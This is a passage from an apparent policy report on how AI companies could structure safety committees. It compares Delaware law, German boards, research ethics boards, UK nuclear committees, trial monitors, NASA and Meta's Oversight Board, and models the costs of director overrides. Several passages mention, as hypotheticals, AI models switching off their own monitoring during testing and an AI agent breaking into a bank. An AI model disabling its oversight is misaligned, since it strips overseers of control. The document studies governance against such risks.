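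Delaware's Supreme Court accepted that a committee could have this power even when most of the board had a conflict. But because committee members might go easy on their fellow directors, the company must first prove that the members were independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then decide whether dismissal makes sense. The Weinberg Center for Corporate Governance's *Zapata and Special Litigation Committees* (2024) describes the aim as a balance between ending abusive lawsuits and preserving good ones. The state's Supreme Court upheld a dismissal under this test in 2022, according to Morris James' *Special Committees*.

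### How courts judge independence

A member of a merger committee must have no "material interest" in the deal and no "material relationship" with anyone who does. The Delaware Code defines a material interest as a benefit that could reasonably be expected to impair a director's judgement, but it excludes benefits that all shareholders receive. By that definition, a safety committee member with $50 million in company shares would count as disinterested in a release, because the release would raise the value of everyone's shares. The test works for mergers, where shareholders need protection from one another, but it does not make safety committee members' pay independent of the company's share price.

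Under the 2025 amendment, judges also presume that a listed company's directors are disinterested if the board finds that they meet the stock exchange's definition of independence. To rebut the presumption, a shareholder must produce "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. A controlling shareholder's support for a director's election is not enough on its own to rebut it.

Judges have been stricter with litigation committees, where the company has to prove independence. In 2003 a Delaware judge refused to let a committee of two Stanford University professors end a lawsuit against directors of the software company Oracle. One of the directors also taught at Stanford, and others had given the university large sums or considered doing so. The judge doubted that the professors could comfortably decide whether a colleague and important donors had committed serious wrongdoing, though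 he did not suggest that anyone had bribed them. AI safety is a small field in which many researchers have studied or worked together, so a committee of experts could face the same objection.

### Can a court save a committee from the board?

Delaware courts have sometimes protected a committee from the people it challenged. In April 2020 a special committee of WeWork's board sued SoftBank, the office company's largest backer, over a plan to buy up to $3 billion of WeWork's shares. According to Morris James' *Chancery Resolves Dispute Between Competing Special Committees*, the board initially seemed to support the lawsuit, but SoftBank objected. The directors then voted six to two to create a second committee, with two temporary directors as members. After two months, the new committee decided that the first had lacked the authority to sue.

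WeWork asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge applied the *Zapata* test to the second committee and refused the request, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee’s Motion* (2020) reports.

Conrad Black, the controlling shareholder of the newspaper company Hollinger International, also tried to strip an independent committee of its power by changing the company's bylaws. According to *Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court in Hollinger Case* (2005), the courts struck down the changes because their purpose and effect were unfair.

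A safety committee could not count on the same help. SoftBank and Black had obvious personal interests in silencing a committee, but directors who dissolve a safety committee may simply think its members are too cautious. The business judgment rule would probably protect that decision unless someone could show bad faith or a personal conflict. The WeWork ruling also came eight months after the committee sued, and an AI company could release several models in that time.

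### Germany's supervisory board

German law gives large companies two boards with no members in common. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. It cannot run the company, but either it or the company's articles must specify types of transactions that need its consent. A German AI company could require that consent for the release of its most capable models.

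If the supervisory board refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to decide. Reversing the refusal takes at least three quarters of the votes cast, and the company's articles cannot change that threshold. A listed company must normally give at least 30 days' notice of a shareholders' meeting, so the committee's refusal would hold for about a month even if the shareholders overwhelmingly disagreed.

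In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, though the chair, who usually comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. The country's corporate governance code also recommends fixed pay for supervisory board members. These features reduce the members' dependence on managers and profits, but shareholders, who profit from releases, still decide the final appeal. A second board does not guarantee good oversight either. The payments company Wirecard had one and still collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing.

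### A safety committee required by state law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue that state law should require AI startups to have a safety committee, modeled on the committees that public companies use for audits, executive pay and the nomination of directors. They see the departure of several safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as evidence that its combination of a nonprofit and a business was not working. They acknowledge that a compulsory committee would cost startups money but think the danger justifies it.

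The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. They could come from universities, AI laboratories or elsewhere in the private sector. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors, could publish a list of candidates. This would help small companies find qualified people, but the association should not decide who is on the list, because its members want the companies they invest in to grow.

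The committee would use experts inside and outside the company to track the risks and benefits of its AI. It would also require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the company's safety rules, but it would only "review and recommend to the Board" what those rules should be. Fan and Nguyen do not give it a veto over releases. A law based on their proposal would guarantee that every AI startup had three directors responsible for safety, which is more than California or New York requires, but the full board could still reject their advice by a simple vote.

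Delaware's legislature could go further and require the committee's approval for a release. Section 141(a) lets other provisions of the same statute limit the board's authority, so companies would not need to amend their charters. But a state's company law governs only companies that incorporate there. An AI company that disliked the veto could reincorporate in Nevada or Texas, as Tesla did in Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. A federal law, or a state law covering every company that sells AI models in the state, would be harder to avoid.

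## Who has the last word on safety in other fields?

An American university cannot run a study on people that its ethics board has rejected, even if its president wants to. A British nuclear operator can reject its safety committee's advice but must tell the regulator why. In clinical trials, at NASA and at Meta, the organisation's leaders make the final decision on the biggest questions. An advisory committee can still be hard to ignore if a regulator will hear about the disagreement and can stop the work, but most AI safety committees have no such regulator.

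### Research ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it begins. Many universities and hospitals run their own boards, and commercial boards review studies for a fee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, lets an institution's officials turn down a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research" if the board has not. The Code has the same rule for studies under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

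A dean who thinks the board was too lenient can cancel an approved study, but she cannot approve one that the board has refused. Researchers whose study is refused receive written reasons and can reply. They may persuade the board or redesign the study, but they cannot appeal to a more senior university official.

The law protects a research review board's decisions better than it protects the board's members. A board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members cannot vote on a study if they have a conflicting interest in it. But the institution appoints them, and the federal rules do not set their pay or protect them from dismissal. Many are professors who review their colleagues' work alongside their ordinary jobs.

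Universities have a strong reason to respect the system, because the government can cut off their research. In June 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The next month federal regulators suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The university's board could have vetoed the study, but it approved it without knowing of the danger, because neither the board nor the researchers had found older reports that the chemical could damage the lungs.

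Researchers can also look for a more lenient board. The federal rule requires approval from "an IRB", which does not by itself stop a sponsor from taking a refused study to another one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that its investigators had invented a company and a dangerous-sounding surgical gel, and asked three commercial boards to approve a trial. Two refused, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast closed later that year after the FDA restricted its work. The FDA had considered making sponsors disclose earlier refusals but dropped the idea in 2006.

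The best-known evidence on delay comes from a low-risk observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. Lee Green of the University of Michigan and his colleagues reported in 2006 that staff had spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months getting approval, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Every site received the same proposal. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants.

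Since 2020, federal rules have generally required a single board to review federally funded studies at several American sites. An AI company would avoid most of the delay that Green's team described, because one committee would review each model. The inconsistency would instead appear between companies. One company's committee might refuse a model that can find software flaws by itself, while a competitor's approves a very similar one.

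If a review board refuses a professor's study, the professor may lose a grant and a year's work. Refusing an AI model could cost a company billions of dollars, so its executives would have far more reason to replace the board's members or find a more lenient board.

### Safety committees at British nuclear sites

Every British nuclear site operates under a licence with 36 standard conditions. Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee and to ask for its advice on important safety matters (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Licence condition handbook*, 2017). The operator may reject that advice, in whole or in part, but it must notify the regulator as soon as practicable and give its reasons.

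Nuclear operators remain responsible for safety, and their safety committees only advise them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, updated in March 2026, says operators should not require the committee to "agree, endorse or approve" proposals, because that could undermine its advisory role. If the committee had to approve each proposal, managers could blame its members after an accident.

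The regulator has a good deal of control over the committee. It approves the committee's terms of reference, and the operator cannot change them without its consent. The operator appoints at least seven members, but the regulator can reject any of them. The regulator also receives a full record of the committee's discussion within 14 days of each meeting, so an operator can't easily hide a warning by leaving it out of a summary, as Larkfield's managers could.

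The operator pays the members. Only one of the seven has to be independent, and a meeting needs five members, including an independent one, so it can consist of four employees and one outsider. But the test of independence is strict. A member fails it if she benefits, or is likely to benefit, from the operator other than through her committee fees. This excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants and, as worded, would also exclude shareholders. A retired employee can count as independent, but not as the committee's only independent member. Condition 13 does not stop the operator from dismissing members.

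Operators must report when they reject the committee's formal advice, but not when they reject its other comments. The guide defines formal advice as advice that, if ignored, could seriously harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. Limiting the duty to formal advice spares the regulator reports of trivial disagreements, but it gives managers a reason to press members to record a serious warning as a comment. The members' best protection is the meeting record, which lets the regulator judge for itself how serious a warning was.

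Condition 13 does not require anyone to publish the notices of rejected advice, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often operators reject advice or what happens next. They can, however, see the regulator's power. In 2018 EDF, the company that runs Britain's nuclear power stations, found more cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut for almost two and a half years, until the regulator was satisfied that it could run safely for another limited period. That case involved the regulator's authority, not the committee's, but it shows why an operator would hesitate to send the regulator a weak reason for ignoring its own experts.

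The main drawback is delay. The committee can give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, and staff have to prepare papers well in advance. An operator may set up a faster route for urgent proposals if the regulator approves it. Under the guide, operators may use this route only for genuine safety reasons, never for commercial convenience. An AI company with a similar route could use it to withdraw a dangerous model at short notice, but not to launch a new model before a competitor.

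The guide also warns that complying with Condition 13 does not prove that a committee is effective. Inspectors can count the members and check the minutes, but it is harder for them to find out whether anyone asked a difficult question.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In many clinical trials, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is receiving the new drug. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, should not see early comparisons of the two groups either, because they might influence how it runs the trial. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews those comparisons and recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

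In clinical trials, the sponsor makes the final decision, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which the agency still listed as a draft in July 2026. The law requires a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one if patients are at risk of death or serious harm.

The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members. The FDA says they should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no role in running the trial. A written charter should explain how the sponsor can remove members or disband the committee, and how the sponsor will report its reasons to the FDA. These are recommendations, so they protect members less than a law would.

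A drug trial's monitoring committee gets its influence largely from its information. By 2006 Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug it was testing in some 15,000 patients. The monitoring committee found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. No individual doctor could have noticed a difference of 31 deaths across thousands of patients. On December 2, 2006, the committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer stopped it that day. Pfizer lost more than $20 billion in value when the stock market next opened.

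Pfizer followed the committee's advice although it had the legal right to ignore it, which is strong evidence that advice can work even when it is very expensive to follow. But the deaths had destroyed the drug's commercial prospects. The FDA was unlikely to approve it, and patients' families would have sued if Pfizer had kept giving it to patients. An AI model that fails a safety test may still be worth billions of dollars, and no federal agency has to approve it before it goes on sale, so its maker would have much less reason to follow a committee's advice.

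Committees can also take their concerns beyond the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told both the company and the federal institute helping to oversee the trial that the figure might be based on outdated data. The institute made the concern public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published a slightly lower figure of 76%. Because the committee had also told the institute, the company could not keep the disagreement private.

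Stopping a trial early can also leave it unclear whether a drug works. In March 2019 Biogen ended two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When more data came in, one of the trials appeared to have succeeded. Scientists argued for years about whether the drug worked, and the data from the unfinished trials were inconclusive.

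The FDA warns against choosing committee members with strong known views about the treatment, because they may not read the results fairly. This advice would be awkward for AI companies because many AI safety experts, including Paul Christiano of OpenAI's committee, have strong public views about the technology they would oversee. The FDA also recognises that too narrow a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. A sensible compromise would be to accept members with firm opinions about AI in general but exclude those who had already promised to approve or block a particular model.

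AI companies could more easily copy the way information flows in a clinical trial, where an independent statistician prepares the confidential comparison and presents it to the committee in a closed session. An external evaluator could send raw test results straight to the safety committee. The company's engineers would eventually need most of the results to fix the model, but the evaluator could keep some test questions secret so that nobody could train the model to pass them.

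### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Investigators also blamed NASA's culture, in which cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted one investigator, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

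The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently check that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost.

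The proposal separated safety officials from the pressure to meet deadlines, which a ban on shares would not remove. NASA engineers own no stake in a launch, but a manager who has promised to fly in July may not want to hear about a problem in June. An AI company's head of safety could face the same pressure if she also had to deliver the next model on time.

NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. These officials could formally object to a decision and take the objection as far as the agency's head, the administrator, who had the last word. They worked for NASA, and its leaders could replace them.

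The new system was seriously tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that they were worried about foam on small ramps on the fuel tank. NASA's engineers had put the problem in their worst category, meaning that over about 100 flights the foam would probably cause catastrophic damage. No shuttle had flown with a system in that category.

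The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. He wanted to finish building the International Space Station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010, and he thought the foam threatened the vehicle more than the crew. If it damaged Discovery, the astronauts could wait on the station for a rescue flight. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reported that Scolese and O'Connor accepted the launch for the same reason. Both added handwritten notes to the launch certificate saying they had voted no but did not object to going ahead.

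Discovery flew in July and returned safely. That does not prove Griffin right, because most flights would have gone well even if the engineers' estimate was correct. The way he made the decision is more reassuring, because he attended the review, heard the objections himself and formally accepted the risk, and the two officials then explained their votes to reporters. After Columbia, NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew. The technical authority may have contributed, but NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and began inspecting each shuttle in orbit.

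The rescue flight did not fully answer the objections. Harwood points out that the rescue shuttle would have used the same ramps, so NASA might have had to risk a second crew to save the first. O'Connor agreed that the decision would have been hard.

NASA later weakened the separation the Columbia investigators had wanted. The GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) found that two officials with technical authority over the agency's new rocket, crew capsule and ground systems also helped manage the work and its resources. They therefore faced the cost and schedule pressures they were supposed to resist. GAO noted that the investigators had named this kind of tension as a contributing cause of the Columbia accident.

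NASA defended the arrangement and only partly agreed with the criticism. Officials thought their streamlined management of the three programmes saved money and improved efficiency, which is probably why the two jobs had gradually merged. NASA restored the separation, which seven deaths had shown was needed, only after an outside auditor criticised the arrangement. It separated the engineering roles in February 2018 and the safety roles in March 2019.

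NASA's recent record is mixed. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble on its first flight with astronauts in 2024. NASA brought the capsule home empty and left its two astronauts on the space station until March 2025. NASASpaceflight (2026) calls this the correct decision, because the capsule had another propulsion failure on the way down. But it reports that an independent investigation found mistakes in contract management, oversight, technical rigour and leadership from the start of the programme.

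In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category. According to ClickOrlando (2026), he said NASA should have done so immediately, and he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on track. More than 20 years earlier, the Columbia investigators had wanted people with no responsibility for the schedule to decide what counted as an anomaly, but schedule pressure apparently still affected how NASA described this failure.

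### Meta's Oversight Board

NASA's administrator can overrule his safety officials on anything. Meta has given up the power to overrule its Oversight Board on individual posts, unless obeying the board would break the law. It only has to consider the board's policy recommendations and respond to them publicly.

In January 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up. In June, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but, in August, declined to suspend the accounts. The board's order on the video was binding, but Meta had the final say on the much more important question of whether Hun Sen could keep posting.

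The board can also have no part in the biggest decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily. It could still rule on individual posts under the new rules, but it had no power to stop Meta from adopting them.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have better protection than those of the other four bodies. Their pay comes from a trust, to which Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. They serve three-year terms, with a limit of three terms. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide a case. Meta still appoints the trustees and decides whether to put in more money when the trust runs low.

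In 2021 the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a separate review system for politicians, celebrities and other prominent users. The members had secure pay and seats, but they still depended on Meta to tell them how its systems worked.

The board can also take up to 90 days to decide a standard case, though in 2023 it introduced a faster process and decided its first two urgent cases, on the war between Israel and Hamas, in 12 days. In most cases a post has already spread by the time the board rules on it. An AI company could hold back a model until its committee decided, but under the same limit that could delay the release by three months.

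### Can AI companies learn from the Oversight Board?

In their July 2026 essay, Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies need oversight bodies now because legislation is too slow. By the time lawmakers respond to one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. Yoshino and Lemos want companies to set up these bodies before a catastrophe, unlike Meta, which created its board only after several crises.

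Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to apply standards that the company cannot change whenever it finds them inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law as well as Meta's own rules. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models because there is no way to enforce it, and complain that the agreement governing the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not public.

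This is a useful addition to the five tests, because even a well-protected committee can do little if the company rewrites the safety rules just before a vote. But the Oversight Board could find outside standards much more easily than an AI committee could, because human rights law has a long history of cases about free speech. That law doesn't cover how often a model may try to switch off its own monitoring before a company should keep it off the market. An AI committee would need technical standards, and companies and researchers are still arguing about those.

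Yoshino and Lemos also want oversight bodies to publish their decisions with reasons, so that outsiders can criticise them and later members can treat them as precedents. A safety committee would have to leave out details that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. It could still publish the vote, the main reasons and the conditions it set, which is more than OpenAI's committee does.

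Both authors sit on the Oversight Board, so they know it first-hand but also have an interest in presenting it as a model. They admit that it is "far from perfect". Hun Sen's case is a reason for some caution about the board's record, because a company can accept most of a board's recommendations and still reject the most important ones.

### The five arrangements compared

| Body | Who decides if it objects? | Who pays the members? | Who can remove them? | Main cost |
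|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research ethics board | The board; officials cannot approve what it has refused | The institution or commercial board, if they are paid | Usually the institution or the board's owner | Delay, and different answers to the same proposal |
| British nuclear safety committee | The operator, which must give the regulator its reasons | The operator | The operator; the regulator can also reject members | Time spent on papers and formal meetings |
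| Data monitoring committee | The trial's sponsor | The sponsor | Usually the sponsor, under the charter | Stopping early can leave the results unclear |
| NASA's technical authority | The administrator | NASA | NASA's leaders | Separate staff, and a constant pull towards combining roles |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board on single posts; Meta on policy | A trust that Meta funds | The trustees, but not over a decision in a case | Up to 90 days for a standard case |

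### What works without a regulator?

The British rule depends most heavily on a regulator. An operator has to explain itself to regulators who can shut its site and who, like their American counterparts with resident inspectors, know the site well enough to recognise a poor excuse. If an AI company sent its reasons for overriding its safety committee to a government office that could not act on them, its directors would have little to fear. The European Commission is a more promising recipient because, under the AI Act, it can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine it for refusing. Without a regulator, a company could still publish its reasons, but it would risk only its reputation.

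The ethics boards' veto needs outside enforcement too. A company can write the same veto into its certificate of incorporation, but universities obey the boards partly because they could lose federal money if they didn't. Government also has to deal with researchers who take a refused study to another board. Data monitoring committees need less help from the law, though sponsors know the FDA will eventually review the trial and decide whether the drug can be sold.

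Several other features work without a regulator. A company can send raw test results straight to its safety committee, pay the committee's members through a trust, and keep safety officials out of jobs with launch deadlines. It can also record every objection in writing and require the chief executive to hear each one in person, as Griffin did. NASA's experience suggests that an outsider should check these arrangements every few years, because managers may gradually undo them to save money.

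Clinical trials offer the best example for fast model releases. Before a trial, the monitoring committee agrees with the sponsor on when it will meet, what data it will see and which results would justify stopping. An AI committee could do the same while engineers were still training the model, so it would not have to invent its standards in launch week. Suppose Larkfield's committee had decided in advance to refuse any model that switched off its monitoring in more than one run in 1,000. The new model did so in 6 of 2,000 runs, or three in 1,000. If the outside evaluator had reported that count directly to the committee, the managers could not have buried it on page 212, and the members could have refused the release the same day.

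The FDA also recognises that a committee may be impractical for a very short trial. One of its solutions is to pause before each dose increase so that the committee can review the results. A company could similarly release a model to 1,000 trusted customers, let the committee study two weeks of data, and then open it to everyone. This would take far less time than a 90-day review. It would not work for a model whose weights (the numbers that make it run) are published, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. It would also come too late for a model that causes harm during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. For those risks, the committee would have to do its first review before testing began.

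## Should directors be able to override the safety committee?

An override would let directors release safe models that the committee had refused, but also some dangerous ones. It is worth having only if directors can tell the two apart and a dangerous release would do limited harm. For the gravest risks the possible harm is too large, so the committee's refusal should be final. Even a final refusal works only if people are willing to obey it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, as they had a clear legal right to do, but he was back within five days.

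### The case for an override

Directors are legally responsible for the company, so it can seem unfair to hold them to decisions they cannot change. British nuclear regulators use similar reasoning when they insist that a site's safety committee should only advise. Fan and Nguyen also leave the final decision with the full board, although they want the law to require a committee at every AI startup. But a one-way veto leaves directors some control, since they must still approve every release and the committee can only block one. In Delaware, when a company's charter gives one of the directors' powers to someone else, that person also takes on the duties that come with it.

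Directors also see more of the company than a safety committee does. They may know that hospitals are waiting for a new model because the old one makes more mistakes, or that the company will run out of cash in two months. Rick Smith, the chief executive of the police equipment maker Axon, thought his AI ethics board was missing the benefits of drones that carry Tasers. The board had advised against even a small trial, but he believed the drones could save lives in mass shootings, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

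Managers could tell a safety committee about all these benefits before it votes. If the members still refuse, most of what the directors know and the committee doesn't will be about money. But directors who have worked with a chief executive for years may, for example, be better able to judge whether she will keep a promise to fix a flaw after launch.

Committees can also be too cautious, and Fried and Reiter worry about overseers who are accountable to nobody. A committee of biosecurity experts might refuse a model because it answers advanced questions about viruses, and give too little weight to the vaccine researchers who need those answers. Refusals are rarely permanent, though. The company can add a safeguard, run another test and ask again, so a mistaken refusal usually delays the product by months rather than ending it. If a stubborn committee refuses the same safe model four times,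 the company needs a remedy, but this could be a slow procedure for replacing members instead of a quick vote to overrule them.

Shareholders can vote out directors who approve a disastrous release, but not trustees who choose their own successors. This is an advantage of leaving decisions with directors. However, shareholders also profit from releases, while a family that loses its savings because an AI agent broke into a bank has no vote.

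### The case against

Directors who can override a safety committee's refusal will come under commercial pressure to do so. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, quotes the letter and proposes that a company's workers elect a second chamber, which would sit alongside the investors' board and could veto the main strategic decisions. Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, used the economists' phrase "amoral drift" for the way the profit motive overcomes a company's social aims. Board Agenda reports that he thought nobody had yet designed a company that could reliably avoid it.

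These critics might not trust a safety committee either. The letter's signatories doubted that any special company structure would be enough, and Tallarita concluded that governments would have to regulate catastrophic risks. Directors differ in how much pressure they face. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. Not For Private Gain calls this rule the most important of the 20 concessions the company made to the attorneys general. A director who followed it strictly and owned no shares would have much less reason to release a model that the committee had found dangerous.

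Most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are outside the company. Yoshino and Lemos would make an outside body's decisions binding, so directors could not override them. One reply is that directors have a reason to care about outsiders because courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. That may work for a leak that costs customers $500 million, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

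Some releases also can't be undone, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. Tallarita warned that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for even a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". But many companies run their models on computers they control and can switch a model off within minutes of a bad report. Refusals can do permanent harm too. If a model would help doctors find tumours earlier, some patients may die during a six-month delay. Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to make a refusal final for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not for a new shopping assistant.

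### How many mistakes would an override correct?

Suppose a company plans to release 100 models, 10 of which are unsafe. The safety committee blocks 8 of the unsafe models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. The directors then override the committee and release 6 of the 9 safe models it blocked and 3 of the 8 unsafe ones.

With the override, unsafe releases rise from 2 to 5 and wrong refusals fall from 9 to 3. The directors correct six mistakes and make three new ones, so the override is worthwhile only if one unsafe release costs less than two wrong refusals. If a wrong refusal costs $3 billion, an unsafe release would have to cost less than $6 billion.

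These directors do better than chance. If they had picked 9 of the 17 refusals at random, they would on average have overturned about five wrong refusals and four right ones. Overrides would then have been worthwhile only if an unsafe release did barely more harm than a wrong refusal.

The break-even point is the number of wrong refusals that the directors correct divided by the number of right refusals that they overturn. The table shows how it changes with less conflicted directors or a different committee. In the examples with a weaker and a stronger committee, the directors override the same proportions of wrong and right refusals as in the original example, so some figures are fractions.

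| Situation | Refusals overridden | Unsafe releases | Wrong refusals | Override pays if one unsafe release costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 wrong, 3 right | Rise from 2 to 5 | Fall from 9 to 3 | 2 wrong refusals |
| Less conflicted directors | 6 wrong, 1 right | Rise from 2 to 3 | Fall from 9 to 3 | 6 wrong refusals |
| Weaker committee, which blocks 4 unsafe and 18 safe models | 12 wrong, 1.5 right | Rise from 6 to 7.5 | Fall from 18 to 6 | 8 wrong refusals |
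| Stronger committee, which blocks 8 unsafe and 3 safe models | 2 wrong, 3 right | Rise from 2 to 5 | Fall from 3 to 1 | Two-thirds of a wrong refusal |

If directors are less conflicted, letting them override the committee can be worthwhile even when releasing an unsafe model is five times as bad as blocking a safe one. The case for an override is also stronger when the committee is weaker, because directors have more mistakes to correct. But the company with the weaker committee would release six unsafe models even if its directors never overrode a decision, so it would do better to improve the committee. With the stronger committee, an override would be worthwhile only if blocking a safe model were worse than releasing an unsafe one.

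Directors may count only the company's share of the costs. Suppose each wrong refusal costs the company $3 billion, and each unsafe release costs the company $1 billion and outsiders $20 billion. In the original example, the company gains $15 billion from overriding and outsiders lose $60 billion. With the less conflicted directors, the company gains $17 billion and outsiders lose $20 billion. Overriding does more harm than good in both cases, but a board that looked only at the company's accounts would see a large gain.

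Nobody knows the error rates, because OpenAI's committee has formally requested a delay only twice and outsiders usually can't find out whether a blocked model would have caused harm.

The example also assumes that everyone behaves the same way whether or not an override exists. Committee members who know that directors can reverse their decisions might reject models more freely, or they might approve a doubtful model to avoid being overruled publicly. Managers might spend the weeks after a refusal lobbying the directors instead of fixing the model.

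### Limits on an override

A delaying veto of, say, 90 days works well for flaws that engineers can fix in that time. Outside evaluators could also use the delay to repeat a disputed test. If their results persuaded the directors in the original example to keep two of the three dangerous models off the market, those directors would do as well as the less conflicted ones in the table, apart from any losses from waiting.

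A delaying veto does little against directors who have made up their minds and can wait. The committee should therefore be able to extend the delay if the company has not done the tests or repairs the committee asked for.

Requiring a supermajority of directors to override the safety committee may add little protection if directors tend to vote together. Suppose each of nine directors has a 60% chance of supporting a mistaken override, and each decides independently. A simple majority would approve it 73% of the time, while a rule requiring seven votes would cut that to 23%. But directors hear the same briefings and often own shares in the same company. If all nine always voted together, the chance would be 60% under either rule. It would be better to count only the votes of directors who own no shares in the company and don't work for it.

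The company could also require directors to give written reasons before an override takes effect. They should identify the finding they dispute, set out their evidence and record each director's vote. A director may hesitate to sign a statement that a judge could read after a disaster. However, lawyers can write a justification for almost any decision, and a careful memo might even protect the directors under the business judgment rule.

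A safety committee could also attach conditions to a refusal in case the directors override it. Axon's ethics board did something similar when it advised against the trial of armed drones. Its members knew the company might go ahead anyway, so they insisted on the controls a responsible trial would need, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Directors who overrode a safety committee could be required to meet its conditions or explain publicly why they wouldn't.

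Directors who overrule the committee are more likely to take their reasons seriously if they must send them to a regulator that can stop the release, as nuclear operators do in Britain. In the United States, the obvious recipient would be the federal AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but companies don't need its approval to release a model. PBS News also described requests for informal reports to a White House office, so the directors' reasons could quickly reach officials who want the model on sale. A company could send the same reasons to the European Commission and a state attorney general two weeks before the release, to give officials outside Washington time to act.

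Publishing an override would let customers, insurers and employees respond to it. In the experiment by Rose and colleagues, publicity also made directors who owned shares more willing to oppose managers. But managers who fear bad publicity may ask members to raise their worries informally, so that the committee never issues a refusal that would have to be published. The publication rule should therefore cover every written objection, and the committee itself should publish the notice.

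The committee's veto could be final for only the gravest risks, with directors free to override its other decisions. Suppose that 2 of the 8 models the committee rightly blocks could help someone make a biological weapon, and that releasing either would do as much harm as 50 wrong refusals. Releasing any of the other 6 would do as much harm as one. If directors release one of the weapons models and two of the others, they do harm equal to 52 wrong refusals to correct 6. If the veto over weapons risks were final, they could release only the two less dangerous models, so the override would do harm equal to 2 wrong refusals, still correct 6, and be worth having.

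This arrangement depends on who decides which risks are grave. Directors could call a weapons risk ordinary and override the refusal, while a committee could call any model it disliked a weapons risk. The company and the committee could prevent most of these disputes by agreeing on a short list of risks and test results before testing begins. An outside evaluator could settle the rest within a few days, and the refusal should stand in the meantime. The committee would still use its final veto to block some safe models by mistake. But even if that stopped the directors from correcting two of the six mistakes in the example, they would still correct the other four.

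### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had more formal power in 2023 than its safety committee has now. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors could not vote them out. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which summarises reporting by The New Yorker, says one of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had collected about seventy pages of internal messages to support the case against the two men. The directors did not publish the messages at the time.

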